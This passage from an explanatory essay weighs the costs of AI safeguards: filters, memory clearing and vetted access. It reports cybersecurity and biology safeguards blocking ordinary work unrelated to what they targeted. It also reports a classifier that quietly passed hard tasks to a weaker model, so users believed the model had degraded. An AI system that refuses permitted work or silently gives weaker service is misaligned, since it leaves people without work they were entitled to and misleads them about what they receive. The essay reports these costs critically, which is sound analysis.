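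Safeguards can also hinder people whose work is unrelated to what is being restricted. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, reports a 5.1-point gap between them on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and attributes it to cybersecurity safeguards that fired on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The post also recalls that when Fable 5 returned in July after an export ban, users were convinced that it had become less intelligent. An outside tester found that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to a weaker model.

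Filters have the advantage that a developer can lift them for particular people without building another model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity to apply for the less restricted version. Anthropic has to vet the applicants.

Clearing the memory causes little trouble on short jobs but is irritating on long ones. The agent in the Spanish greenhouse would have to rediscover every morning that the vents run on UTC, unless someone wrote it down. Testing with material supplied takes experts' time but doesn't inconvenience users.

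These drawbacks affect how long a restriction lasts. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to make leading systems more capable, and warns that safety strategies that can't keep up with competitors may become obsolete. Anthropic narrowed its biology filter within two months of launch because the filter was blocking so many legitimate users, and the company could still block the requests that worried it most. A company selling deliberately narrow systems would have less room to adjust, because its customers could compare each system with a rival's general assistant.
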